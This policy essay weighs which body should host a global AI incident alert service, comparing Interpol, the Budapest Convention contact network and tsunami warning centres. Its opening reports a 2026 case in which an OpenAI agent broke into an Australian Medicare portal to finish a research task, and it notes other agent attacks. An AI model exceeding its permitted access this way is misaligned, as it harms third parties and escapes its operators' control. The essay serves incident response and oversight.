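# Who should host a global early-warning and emergency alert service for AI?

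## What would a global AI alert service do, and what must its host provide?

A global alert service for AI would receive warnings of AI emergencies at any hour, check them and pass them on to governments. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. An AI emergency is an incident, confirmed or credibly suspected, that threatens severe harm across borders and needs action within hours or days. No international body has the job of running such a service. Which organisation or arrangement should host it depends on what the work involves. An Australian case from 2026 gives a fair idea of that work, because nearly every stage of the case went slowly.

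### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing an internal model as an agent, a system that carries out a task on its own by browsing, writing code and running commands. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), its task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, and it opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline built from emails and text messages that the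 government tabled in parliament, dates the breach to about 4 to 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

OpenAI's security team had a written record of the breach by 12 August. It came out of a review of "billions" of agent runs, which the company began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Another 29 days went by before OpenAI told anyone in Australia, a gap that the company put down to "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported. The email left at 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time, 83 days after the breach. (The figure of 84 days in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* runs from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.)

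OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, collects security tips from the public. Nobody there opened it for almost 36 hours. Staff found it in a daily sweep on Friday afternoon, began validating it on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email, as did Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the government created to "monitor, test and share information" on AI risks, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*.

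A warning could have been sent much sooner. OpenAI or the Australian government might have noticed the intrusion in June, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wants to know why government systems did not, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). On 12 August OpenAI knew enough to make a provisional phone call. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice, if Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* is right. From 11 September Services Australia could have told the AI Safety Institute, which could have told its counterparts abroad in case the same models had visited their governments' sites too. At each of these points the sender would have had to work out whom to tell, and there was no international body to receive the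 warning.

No one was required to report the incident, either. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told the Australian parliament that reporting such cases is currently at their own discretion and that they would welcome a duty to report, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. The Australian government now plans to require "rapid" disclosure and create a regulator to enforce it, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. That may get the next company to notify the government promptly, but it gives the government no way to alert everyone else. Yet OpenAI itself calls this kind of incident "an emerging global challenge" in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

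The harm was small. Marles called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and the portal held aggregate statistics, not individual claims. So this was an AI incident but not an emergency. It tested the channel between the company and the government. The message took three months even though the company was cooperative, the government was friendly and there was no time pressure.

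### Six steps from detection to closure

The work falls into six steps: detect, notify, triage, alert, convene and close. The host does only some of them itself.

**Detecting** an incident falls mostly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because they hold the logs of what their agents did. Outside evaluators, national cyber agencies or the victim may also detect it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examines cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system. It finds that detection rests on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. A host cannot fix this from outside, but it can take reports from more than one kind of source. When OpenAI's agents targeted a wiki, the company confirmed it only after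 Reuters had published the story, according to Fortune (2026), so a host that relied on companies alone would have learned of it from the press.

Next a state or company has to **notify** the host. This requires an address that someone reads, a short standard form, and an understanding that the sender may be wrong. A usable first message would cover which system acted, what it did and when, whether it is still running, who else may be affected, how sure the sender is and whom to call back. After the wiki affair, OpenAI said the industry lacks a "clear standard" for reporting misalignment, its term for unintended behaviour by AI (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). The form must also allow for corrections. OpenAI wrote in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, so anyone relying on that message alone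 would have had no reason to change a password. By the end of the month, Anews reported, the company counted credentials among the things its model had accessed.

**Triage** is the first sorting of reports by credibility, severity and urgency. The host needs its own staff for this, including a duty officer who decides whether a report can wait until morning and a technical specialist who can put sensible questions to the developer. They need criteria for escalation, which Somani and colleagues found missing from the industry's safety frameworks. They also need to be willing to work with partial knowledge. Services Australia took four days from opening the email to confirm the flaw, even though it controlled the server and OpenAI had offered supporting evidence. An international host would have neither the server nor the logs. If it waits for certainty, it will usually be late, so it must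 be able to send a message marked "unconfirmed".

The host then has to choose which members to **alert** and send the alert. In the Medicare case, it would have been sensible to call Australia directly, then notify the other members once Services Australia had closed the hole. For a spreading attack, the general notice might come first. The host needs standing permission to send alerts without clearing each text with each government, a secure line, and a named contact office in every member state that is staffed at all hours and can act on an alert. It should also ask for an acknowledgement, which OpenAI's email did not get for a day and a half.

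After an alert, someone has to **convene** the people who can act on it: the affected states, the developer, and perhaps the cloud company whose machines run the system. The host arranges and chairs the call, but governments and companies keep the power to shut down a system or cut off a network. Albanese could raise the matter with Altman in person, but a small state whose hospital system has just failed may not be able to reach the chief executive. For such a state, the host's call could be more useful than the alert.

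To **close** a case, the host tells everyone who received the alert that the incident is over or that the alert was false, and shares what people have learned. In the Medicare case, the account changed after the government went public on 24 September. Marles said then that the agents' contacts with three other Australian bodies appeared "entirely normal", but days later OpenAI listed all four bodies in a statement apologising for unauthorised access. A member that heard only the early version would have a wrong record. Closing also requires permission to share lessons, which governments do not give freely. Australia published 18 recommendations from its own rapid review but held back the findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) noted.

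### Before the harm and during it

Early warning and emergency notification are different jobs, though they are often mentioned together. Early warning deals with signs that come before harm, such as a near miss, a worrying test result, or the same odd behaviour in reports from three countries. Analysts do this work over days or months, and it is acceptable for some of their warnings to come to nothing. Emergency notification deals with harm that is under way or about to start. Duty officers handle it within minutes or hours, and each false alarm makes the next alarm easier to ignore.

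One event can call for both an early warning and an emergency alert. If anyone had caught the Medicare breach in June, the emergency service would have had little to do beyond calling Canberra. An early warning would have been valuable, though, because the breach showed an agent breaking into an outside system to finish a task, several weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It is impossible to know whether the warning would have changed anything in July. The Australian review treats the two functions separately, with one recommendation on mandatory, time-bound reporting and another on near misses, including possible legal protection for those who disclose them. An organisation with good analysts who work only office hours could do early warning well but couldn't handle emergencies outside those hours.

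An operations centre also does much more than a directory, and costs much more to run. A directory is a list of contact points, which someone keeps current and tests by ringing the numbers. Members use it to find one another, then handle the alert themselves. An operations centre has staff on duty day and night who take each message, assess it and follow up with the recipients. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one desk takes a little over four people on 40-hour weeks, or closer to six allowing for leave, sickness and training. Keeping a duty officer and a technical specialist on every shift therefore requires about a dozen salaries, excluding managers.

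The Medicare case shows how much a contact directory, the cheap option, could help. Services Australia had a cyber security operations centre that worked around the clock, but OpenAI wrote to a different address. A directory with the centre's contact details would have saved most of those 36 hours, and perhaps part of the nine days. It would not have shortened the 29 days OpenAI spent checking its facts, and a government could not have used it to check whether an alarming message was genuine.

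### Five tests for a host

A host must pass five yes-or-no tests: mandate, neutrality, technical capacity, membership and speed.

| Test | Question | Where to look for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate: the authority to do the job | Have the members agreed in writing that the host may receive notifications and send alerts without asking them again each time? | Treaty, charter or council decision |
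| Neutrality: independence from any one state or company | Can the host send an alert that embarrasses its most powerful member or funder, without that party being able to stop or rewrite it? | Rules on who clears a message; sources of money and staff |
| Technical capacity: the skill to judge a report | Can the host put someone who understands frontier models on the case within an hour? | Staff on duty; agreements with outside experts |
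| Membership: who is inside | Do all states that are home to frontier developers belong, and can any other state join? | Membership list and rules of admission |
| Speed: time from receipt to delivery | Can the host get a message that arrives at 3 am on a Sunday to the right contact points within an hour? | Records of drills and real alerts |

The one-hour limit in two of the questions is a working figure, and there is a case for a shorter one. Australia's Home Affairs Minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between the discovery of a software weakness and its exploitation has shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics. If he is roughly right, an email sent on discovery but not opened for 36 hours would be read about a day after exploitation began. If the host takes an hour, governments still have most of the 10 hours to act.

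A "yes" based only on documents counts for less in some rows than in others. A charter is enough to confirm a host's mandate, but only practice can confirm how fast the host acts.

### Why the tests pull against one another

Wide membership has advantages. A state is more likely to trust and act on an alert from a body it belongs to, and an AI system on the internet can do damage even in countries that have no AI industry. A central host also reduces the number of communication lines needed. Connecting all 193 members of the United Nations directly to one another would take 18,528 lines, while connecting each of them to one host would take 193.

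Including more governments means that more of them have to agree to the founding text, and if they insist on approving alerts as well, the host can move only as fast as the slowest of them. Sending alerts to more recipients also almost certainly raises the risk of a leak. If, for illustration, each recipient of a confidential alert had a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be just under 10% with 10 recipients and about 86% with 193. The real rate is unknown and surely varies from one government to another. A leak can itself do harm. OpenAI's email described how outsiders could make a government server carry out their commands, which would be dangerous to circulate before the server was fixed. Even with only one company and one government involved, the tabled messages show officials in Canberra worrying that OpenAI would announce the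 breach before they were ready.

A host can reduce this conflict by sending the details to members at risk and only a brief notice to the rest. This makes the host somewhat less neutral, because someone has to decide who gets the details, and the states that don't get them will notice.

Technical capacity and neutrality are also hard to combine, because the people best able to judge a report about a frontier model mostly work for the developers or for agencies of the few governments that test these models. Borrowing these experts would give the host good judgement quickly, but it would also give a rival state grounds to doubt that judgement. The host could avoid this suspicion by training its own staff from many countries, though they would need years to catch up. The host's mandate involves a similar trade-off between authority and speed. A treaty would give firmer authority than an informal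 understanding among officials, but the informal arrangement could begin within a month.

### The candidates

The institute network, formally the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, links government bodies that study and test advanced models.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mainly of wealthy democracies, already runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entries include *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026).

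A United Nations body, either an existing agency or a new office, could offer a seat to nearly every state.

A new treaty secretariat would be a permanent staff that states create for this purpose, with powers that they write down in advance.

Direct channels between states would operate without a central organisation. For example, VOA reported that the US and China agreed to set up an incident channel after their September 2026 summit.

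A layered system would join several of these, with different members and speeds at each level and rules on who passes what to whom.

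## How do international police networks keep a contact on duty in every country?

Police forces have long needed to reach foreign colleagues at any hour, and they have built two kinds of network to do it. Interpol, the International Criminal Police Organization, runs a staffed operations centre for its 196 member countries. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty of the Council of Europe (the human rights organisation in Strasbourg), uses a cheaper arrangement in which each party keeps a contact point on duty and the Council of Europe keeps the list. Interpol's experience also shows that a government can use an alert system against its critics.

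### From one national bureau to 196 countries

Each Interpol member has a National Central Bureau, which handles the country's communications with the organisation. The British bureau is part of the National Crime Agency, as the campaign group Freedom for Eurasia points out. Bureau staff work for their own government, and they alone decide which other agencies in the country may use Interpol's system.

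The bureaus communicate over I-24/7, a secure network that Interpol announced in 2002, according to the International Peace Institute (2012). The hub is the Command and Coordination Centre, which has operations rooms in Lyon, Singapore and Buenos Aires. The rooms hand over to one another, so staff in one can cover much of another's night during their own daytime. They assess incoming messages in four languages, search the databases, follow the news and publish urgent notices outside office hours, according to Interpol's *Command and Coordination Centre* (2025). The General Secretariat, Interpol's permanent staff, has about 1,200 people, a quarter of them police on loan from their governments, according to Interpol's *General Secretariat*.

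Suppose that police in Brazil find an AI agent spreading through hospital networks, apparently under the control of a criminal group. They take the evidence to the Brazilian bureau, which has three ways to warn others under the data rules of Interpol (2024):

- A message goes straight to the bureaus that Brazil selects. Interpol's staff may not normally read it unless Brazil has included them.
- A diffusion also goes straight to selected bureaus, but Interpol records it in a police database at the same time.
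- A notice goes to every member. Only the General Secretariat can publish one, usually because a bureau has asked for it, though it may also act on its own initiative.

If Brazil wants a notice, it sends a request with supporting facts. The secretariat checks the request against the rules, arranges translation and publishes the notice. Every other bureau learns of the notice the day it is published and must pass it to the relevant national authorities "as soon as possible". Anything these authorities find out goes back to Brazil and the secretariat. Once the notice has served its purpose, Brazil must withdraw it and the secretariat cancels it.

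That covers most of the six steps of an alert service, but a same-day alert may be too late in an AI emergency. The centre can act faster in urgent cases that meet criteria for danger and immediacy. Even so, the rules on publishing notices set no deadline in minutes or hours, so Interpol would have to show, in drills or real cases, that it can meet a one-hour limit.

The secretariat also needs the sender's consent to share a private warning with more countries. If Brazil sends a message to Argentina and copies in the secretariat, the secretariat cannot forward it to Chile until Brazil agrees. Governments would probably want the same protection for sensitive reports about AI systems, but it would let a state limit a warning to a few countries while the danger spread to others.

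### Orange for a threat, Purple for a method

Interpol colour-codes its notices so that recipients know at once what the sender wants. According to Interpol's *About Notices*, for example, a Red notice is a request for police to find and arrest someone, and a Yellow notice is a request for help with a missing person. Two of the colours mark notices similar to those an AI alert service would send.

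An Orange Notice warns of an imminent threat to public safety that is likely to injure people or seriously damage property. The threat can be a person, an event, an object, a process or a way of committing a crime. If the threat is not a person, a national law-enforcement authority must have judged it imminent, and the notice must contain enough data to be useful. The sender does not have to know who is responsible. This would suit the hospital case, since police might see what the agent was doing days before they knew who had launched it.

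A Purple Notice describes methods, devices or hiding places that offenders use, or asks other countries for information about them. It can help police recognise the next case even if no attack is under way. *INTERPOL UPDATE* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Gherson, gives the example of a notice about an emerging cryptocurrency fraud. By June 2026, Interpol had published 25 Purple Notices that year, about one a week, and 820 in total were still active.

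An AI service could use the same split, with one form for emergencies and another for early warnings. The Medicare breach would have suited the second form. A case could also move between the forms. Interpol's secretariat can replace an Orange Notice with another type of notice when the threat is no longer imminent, after consulting the bureau that requested it.

Interpol can change its message types without rewriting its constitution. The General Assembly, the annual meeting of all members, approves new categories. Interpol is now piloting a Silver Notice for tracing criminal assets. In November 2025, the Assembly deleted the rule on notices for stolen works of art, which police had not used for many years, according to *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026).

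### Vetting after the abuse of Red Notices

Many countries treat a Red Notice as a valid request for provisional arrest, so a government can pursue an opponent who has fled abroad by charging them with a crime such as fraud and asking Interpol to circulate a notice. *INTERPOL's Updated Repository of Practice*, a commentary from a defence law firm, describes such disguised political cases as common for certain countries. It attributes them to a structural weakness, which is that Interpol does not assess whether the charges in a notice are valid.

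In 2016 Interpol added a review team of lawyers, police officers and operations specialists, called the Notices and Diffusions Task Force. According to Interpol's *Compliance and review*, staff and software screen each incoming request for warning signs, such as a subject with refugee status, a recent change of power in the requesting country or a dispute between two members. If they have doubts, they ask the requesting bureau or others for more information, then authorise or refuse the request. Since 2018 the team has also reviewed older Red Notices. If a bureau keeps sending improper requests, Interpol can review all its traffic more closely or suspend its right to send any. It has applied such measures to several bureaus since 2012.

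People who think Interpol holds improper data about them can complain to a separate body, the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files. ECBA's *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026), a report by European criminal lawyers, still finds significant public concern about abuse and calls for reform of the commission.

The type of alert determines how much it is checked before delivery. Other members can't look up a Red Notice until the task force has approved it. A diffusion seeking someone's arrest reaches the chosen bureaus by email immediately, with a warning that the review is unfinished. The data in Orange and Purple Notices are also visible immediately, with a similar warning, and staff can block them if doubts arise.

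This is roughly the right order for AI emergencies too, though the case for it is weaker if recipients are likely to take drastic action, such as cutting off a cloud provider that hospitals rely on. Withdrawing an alert also requires work from recipients. Interpol removes a cancelled Red Notice from its own databases immediately, but members that copied the data have to correct their own records.

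### What Article 3 would keep out

Article 3 of Interpol's constitution forbids it from undertaking activities of a political, military, religious or racial character. This helps police from countries hostile to each other work together on murder or fraud. But the same rule could keep Interpol out of some of the most dangerous AI emergencies, such as an attack by a foreign army's AI system, a malfunctioning autonomous weapon or a government's use of AI agents to disrupt an election abroad.

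It would not rule out every case with a political side, because Interpol weighs whether the political or the ordinary criminal element predominates. But in the first hours of an attack, nobody may know whether criminals or an intelligence service sent the agent, so Interpol may lack the facts to decide. Its reviewers are also more cautious when two member countries are in dispute. A warning from one rival about another would therefore tend to get the slowest review, even though it might be the one that other governments most needed to hear.

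An accident may not fit Interpol's main channels, which carry information about crime. The Medicare breach was not obviously a crime, because OpenAI had not asked its agent to break in and computer-crime laws usually depend on intent. The data rules also allow processing for "any other legitimate purpose" under separate conditions, which might cover an accidental breach, but duty officers shouldn't have to decide that while an agent is still running. The General Assembly could create an AI notice by an ordinary decision, but the notice would still be subject to Article 3.

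### Contact points without an operations centre

Article 35 of the Budapest Convention requires every party to name a contact point that is available day and night, but the convention has no equivalent of the rooms in Lyon, Singapore and Buenos Aires. Eurojust's *24/7 Points of Contact under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention* (2022) notes that joining the network is a condition of joining the treaty. By November 2025, 81 parties had contact points, most of them in the police, according to the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025). The network's directory gives each office's contact details, languages, hours and instructions.

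The network is mainly used to preserve electronic evidence before it disappears. An investigator in one country asks the contact point in another to have data preserved, and can use a standard template to do so. The formal legal request follows later. Contact points can also handle emergencies. At a 2023 meeting, Türkiye described working with the American contact point on a bomb alert.

Running a contact point does not have to cost much. The Council of Europe's *2023 Meeting of the 24/7 Network of Contact Points* (2023) describes several national arrangements. Denmark had a team of 15, while Estonia reported no additional cost for round-the-clock cover. There, a desk that already handles Interpol and Europol traffic takes the call, and the cybercrime unit joins only when a case needs its expertise. Hungary's contact point handles about 100 requests a year, too few to justify its own night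 shift.

The Council of Europe tests the network by contacting every office and timing the replies. Each of the two tests below covered 68 countries. The 2024 figures come from the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2024).

| Time since the test message | Countries that had answered, 7 June 2023 | Countries that had answered, 19 February 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
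| 15 minutes | 24 | 24 |
| 30 minutes | 35 | 32 |
| 1 hour | 42 | 38 |
| 12 hours | 59 | 60 |
| 24 hours | 61 | 62 |
| All 68 | within 6 days | within 30 hours |

Even the slowest office in 2024 answered sooner than Services Australia opened OpenAI's email. But the results are poor for an emergency service. Only 56% of the countries answered within an hour in 2024, down from 62% the year before. Both tests were on working days, so the results might well be worse on a Sunday night. A reply also shows only that someone was there, not that they could have found a technical expert or got a server switched off. The Council of Europe (2023) acknowledged that not all contact points were "equally active".

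Regular tests seem worthwhile because they reveal faults when nothing is at stake. During the 2024 test, several countries updated their contact details. A legal duty to keep a contact point evidently doesn't guarantee a quick answer, so a host for AI alerts should publish response times by country to give slow members a reason to improve.

The Budapest network's other weakness is that China is not a member, though the United States and Australia are, so it would leave out one of the two countries that matter most for frontier AI. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is open to all states and provides for a similar network in Article 41, but it takes effect only once 40 states have ratified it. Like the Budapest network, the UN convention's network is for criminal investigations. The United Nations has a separate directory of diplomatic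 and technical contacts for cyber incidents between states.

### What an AI alert service could borrow

The Estonian arrangement looks like the best model for national contact points. A country could give AI alerts to a desk that is already staffed around the clock, with a specialist from its AI safety institute or cyber agency on call. The desk would need short instructions on when to call the specialist, who can authorise action, and how to reach the country's main cloud and AI companies. Participants at the Council of Europe's *2024 Meeting of the 24/7 Network of Contact Points* (2024) heard similar advice that countries in several police networks should consider using the same staff for all of them. Small states would benefit most, since they are unlikely to pay six people to cover AI emergencies alone.

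Interpol's vetting would help an AI alert service less than its message types would. Its task force can check whether a request follows the rules and whether a government may be misusing the system. Someone assessing an AI alert would also have to judge whether the logs are genuine, whether the model could have done what the sender describes, and whether copies are running elsewhere. Lawyers and police officers are not the obvious people to do that. Interpol has a centre for cybercrime and innovation in Singapore, but under its rules a national law-enforcement authority makes the initial judgement behind an Orange Notice about an event or method. A state without its own AI experts would therefore still have to make the hardest judgement itself.

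Sharing data with frontier developers would also be awkward. Interpol needs approval from its General Assembly to make a regular data-sharing agreement with a company. Even with an agreement in place, the secretariat must notify the source of the data before giving it to the company, and the source has 45 days to object. National police could call the developer themselves in the meantime, but then the host would not be part of the important call.

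I would still use Interpol for warnings about criminals who use AI. It has nearly universal membership, a working operations centre and suitable notices, and police would need to know about these cases anyway. For accidents and state attacks, the alert service needs a host whose mandate does not depend on finding a crime.

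## How do tsunami warnings reach every coastal state within minutes?

Tsunami warning centres can alert dozens of governments about ten minutes after a large earthquake, without first having to assign blame. A few states do the technical work, a United Nations body coordinates them, and each government decides what to tell its own public. Until 2004 this arrangement covered the Pacific but not the Indian Ocean.

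### How the Indian Ocean got its warnings

The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission (IOC), UNESCO's marine science body, set up the Pacific tsunami warning system in 1965, after a 1960 earthquake in Chile caused waves that killed people as far away as Hawaii and Japan. The system's hub is the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center, a US government office in Honolulu.

The Indian Ocean had no tsunami warning system on 26 December 2004, when an earthquake off Sumatra caused a tsunami that, according to the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, killed over 230,000 people. The waves took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka and India, long enough for many people there to have walked to safety if someone had warned them.

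Governments met in Kobe and Phuket within five weeks of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. In June 2005 the assembly of the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission created a coordination group for the Indian Ocean, and its members asked for similar systems in the Caribbean and in the north-eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean. The United States and Japan sent interim warnings until 31 March 2013, when centres in Australia, India and Indonesia took over for 28 states. An AI alert service could start in the same way, with existing centres sending alerts while the permanent staff train.

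The states that run the centres pay much of the cost. Australia also supports the Indian Ocean group's secretariat, which works from the Australian weather bureau's offices in Perth. The group encourages its members to contribute voluntarily to an Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission account. The service therefore depends on a few governments continuing to pay for warnings that many others use.

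### Who measures, who forecasts and who warns

Seismometers detect a large earthquake within minutes, but they can't show whether it has moved enough water to cause a dangerous tsunami. The centres need pressure sensors on the deep-sea floor and gauges along the coast to determine that. Countries share many of these readings, and the IOC runs a website where anyone on duty can follow them.

The regional centres, which the IOC calls tsunami service providers, turn the readings into forecasts of wave heights and arrival times. In the Pacific, a Japanese centre covers the north-west alongside the one in Honolulu. The two centres may issue different forecasts because they use different models and estimates of the earthquake. When they do, the Northwest Pacific Tsunami Advisory Center's *Tsunami Bulletin Number 001* (2025) says to use the earlier arrival time.

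Each government decides what warnings to give its public. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025) is described in its own text as information for national authorities, who will set the level of alert in their countries. The center can therefore send a forecast for Chile without Chile's approval, and Chile can decide not to evacuate anyone.

Each state also names a contact point, known in the tsunami system as a focal point. The log of New Zealand's National Emergency Management Agency (2025) shows how quickly a good one can act. On 30 July 2025, local time, the agency's duty centre opened an event four minutes after Honolulu's first message about an earthquake off Russia, and logged a national advisory two minutes later. When its staff first called the country's geological monitoring centre, the seismic signal had not yet reached New Zealand's instruments.

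### The Kamchatka earthquake, minute by minute

That earthquake, off the Kamchatka peninsula, had a magnitude of 8.8 and was the strongest anywhere since 2011. The timeline below draws on the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *29 July 2025 M8.8 Kamchatka Earthquake and Tsunami* (2025), a draft review of how the system performed, and on two sets of slides by the Honolulu centre's director, Chip McCreery. *PTWC Response as a PTWS TSP* covers the international messages, and *PTWC Response as a US TWC* covers the American ones.

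| Time (UTC) | Time since earthquake | Event |
|---|---:|---|
| 23:24, 29 July | 0 | The earthquake begins |
| 23:27 | 3 min | A seismic alarm sounds in the United States |
| 23:34 | 10 min | Honolulu's first message: magnitude 8.0, hazardous waves possible in Russia and Japan, no heights yet. Hawaii goes on tsunami watch |
| 23:45 | 21 min | First bulletin from the Japanese centre, also at magnitude 8.0 |
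| about 00:00, 30 July | 35 min | The wave at a deep-sea sensor near Kamchatka peaks at almost 0.9 m |
| 00:16 | 52 min | Honolulu's second message: magnitude 8.7, with wave heights for the north-west Pacific |
| 00:43 | 1 h 18 min | Hawaii moves from a watch to a warning |
| 01:07 | 1 h 43 min | Honolulu's third message: forecast for the whole Pacific |
| 06:09 | 6 h 44 min | A gauge at Kahului, Hawaii, measures 1.74 m |
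| 06:23 | 6 h 58 min | Honolulu raises the magnitude to 8.8 and leaves the forecast unchanged |
| 10:24 | 11 h | Fiji cancels its tsunami watch |
| 19:23 | 20 h | Final bulletin from the Japanese centre |
| 01:57, 31 July | 26 h 32 min | Honolulu's final message |

The first message badly underestimated the earthquake, putting it at magnitude 8.0. At that magnitude, scientists in New Zealand weren't worried about their own coast, according to Civil Defence's *M8.8 Kamchatka earthquake and tsunami* (2025). But the message also forecast that the first wave would reach the Russian city of Petropavlovsk at 23:58. If Honolulu had waited until it had a magnitude of 8.7, its first warning would have gone out 18 minutes after the wave was due. This is a good argument for letting an AI alert service send "unconfirmed" messages, provided it corrects them as quickly as Honolulu did.

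Even ten minutes can be too slow for the nearest coast. Russia's seismic station on Sakhalin had contacted the emergency authorities by 23:29, five minutes before Honolulu's message, and 52% of the countries that answered the IOC's question had acted before the message reached them. In 2018, an earthquake and undersea landslides sent a tsunami into Palu Bay in Indonesia, exposing serious gaps in detection and communication despite the existing systems, according to *Earthquake off Russian coast prompts tsunami warnings and mass evacuations in Pacific*, from the UN's weather agency, WMO.

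Governments used their freedom to differ from the centres. Fiji cancelled its watch more than 15 hours before Honolulu's final message, and the gauge in Suva recorded its highest wave, 7 cm, almost an hour after the cancellation. Countries outside the danger zone also heard from their own providers. The Sri Lankan newspaper Daily Mirror (2025) reported that the Indian Ocean system issued a bulletin at 01:53 UTC saying there was no threat to its region. An AI alert service should also send no-threat bulletins, since officials who see alarming news will otherwise call the host to ask whether they are at risk.

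### How many of the messages arrived

The IOC sent a questionnaire to the Pacific system's 46 member states, and 30 replied. Of these, 28 had received Honolulu's messages. The other two were the United States, which sent the messages, and Guatemala, which relied on its national agency. Most messages arrived within ten minutes, and the average delay was about four minutes. There were four exceptions: the first message took 27 minutes to reach Indonesia, a later one took 74 minutes to reach Costa Rica, and the final one took 43 minutes to reach China and never reached Samoa.

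Only 24 countries reported receiving all 24 messages. That is 86% of those that received any, but just over half of the membership, and the states that didn't answer the questionnaire may well have the weakest offices. The timing also helped, because the first message arrived on Wednesday morning in Fiji and Tuesday evening in Peru, when few people were asleep.

These results look much better than those of the Budapest network, where only 56% of countries answered a test message within an hour. The comparison is a little unfair, because an email can arrive without anyone reading it. A better measure is how soon a government acted. Of 26 countries that gave a time, 16 acted less than half an hour after Honolulu's message, while Kiribati, Vanuatu and Fiji apparently took more than 12 hours.

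At least one of those three long delays is probably a clerical error. The review gives Fiji's delay as 754 minutes, or 12 hours and 34 minutes. But Fiji's own log, in the same review, shows that its first notice went to the media at 11:58 am local time, 34 minutes after the earthquake. Fiji is 12 hours ahead of UTC, so someone probably confused local time with UTC. An AI alert service should give times in UTC on every message and form, since there are already two different counts of the days between the breach and the email in the Medicare case.

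To find such faults before a real earthquake, the coordination groups hold communication tests and ocean-wide exercises, such as IOWave23 in the Indian Ocean, and publish reports on the exercises. The Indian Ocean group also urges national centres to report their warning status to the regional providers, during tests as well as real events, so that the providers can show it on their websites. Everyone can then see which countries have issued a public warning, which an acknowledgement alone would not show.

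### False alarms and mixed messages

The Solomon Islands told the IOC that the Honolulu centre's forecast of waves of 1 to 3 metres had been a false alarm. The Japanese centre had forecast 0.3 to 1 metre, and the waves measured 0.3 to 0.5 metres. The Honolulu centre also warned in its third message that waves of more than 3 metres were possible in Ecuador, but the highest reading for Ecuador in its final message was 1.04 metres, in the Galapagos. However, such readings may make a forecast look worse than it was. Temblor's *2025 Kamchatka tsunami triggered rapid insurance payout in the South Pacific* notes that harbour gauges often underestimate the waves on unprotected shores.

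Of the 23 countries that cancelled a warning or marine advisory, 57% said they did so mainly because there were no damaging waves. Issuing the alerts may still have been right, because countries had to decide hours before the waves arrived. Ten countries moved people out of danger, including almost 25,000 people in Japan.

Conflicting advice also caused trouble. Australia found no threat to its coast but struggled to communicate this because the Honolulu centre's public messages suggested otherwise. It asked the centre to change its public products, and had made similar recommendations before. In American Samoa, some villagers fled to higher ground although the alert was only an advisory, while other residents called the emergency centre to ask what "advisory" meant. French Polynesia complained that the Japanese centre's fourteenth bulletin, issued more than 17 hours after the earthquake,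 still listed a destructive ocean-wide tsunami as a possibility.

Pacific island states have an unusual protection against the cost of a warning. Their regional insurer pays out once the warning center in Honolulu issues a threat message for a country's shores, if the government responds appropriately, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2025). The government doesn't have to wait for a damage inspection. Similar insurance for AI alerts could help a small state afford to disconnect a hospital network based on an early alert. It would also give some recipients a financial interest in the host's decisions, so the host should have no share in the scheme.

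### Early Warnings for All and the Common Alerting Protocol

A warning sent to a government is useful only if the government can pass it on. Kiribati had trouble reaching its outer islands after the Kamchatka earthquake, and the United States reported areas without internet or mobile coverage. The UN's Early Warnings for All initiative, which Secretary-General António Guterres launched in 2022, aims to protect everyone with warning systems for natural hazards by the end of 2027. Its four pillars are knowledge of the risks, detection and forecasting, communication of warnings, and preparedness to respond. A different international organisation leads each pillar. In 2024 the UN counted 108 countries with some capacity for multi-hazard warnings, about twice as many as in 2015. Countries report this capacity themselves, so the count is weak evidence of how well their systems would work at night.

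The part of this work most useful for AI may be the Common Alerting Protocol, an open standard message format for warnings about any kind of hazard. The sender fills in fixed fields, and software can then pass the same alert to phones, broadcasters, sirens and other governments without anyone retyping it. The table below shows the main fields filled in for the previous section's case of an AI agent spreading through hospital networks.

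| Field | Some of the choices | First alert about the hospital agent |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Actual, exercise, test | Actual |
| Message type | Alert, update, cancel, acknowledge | Alert |
| Scope | Public, restricted, private | Restricted |
| Urgency | Immediate, expected, future | Immediate |
| Severity | Extreme, severe, moderate, minor | Severe |
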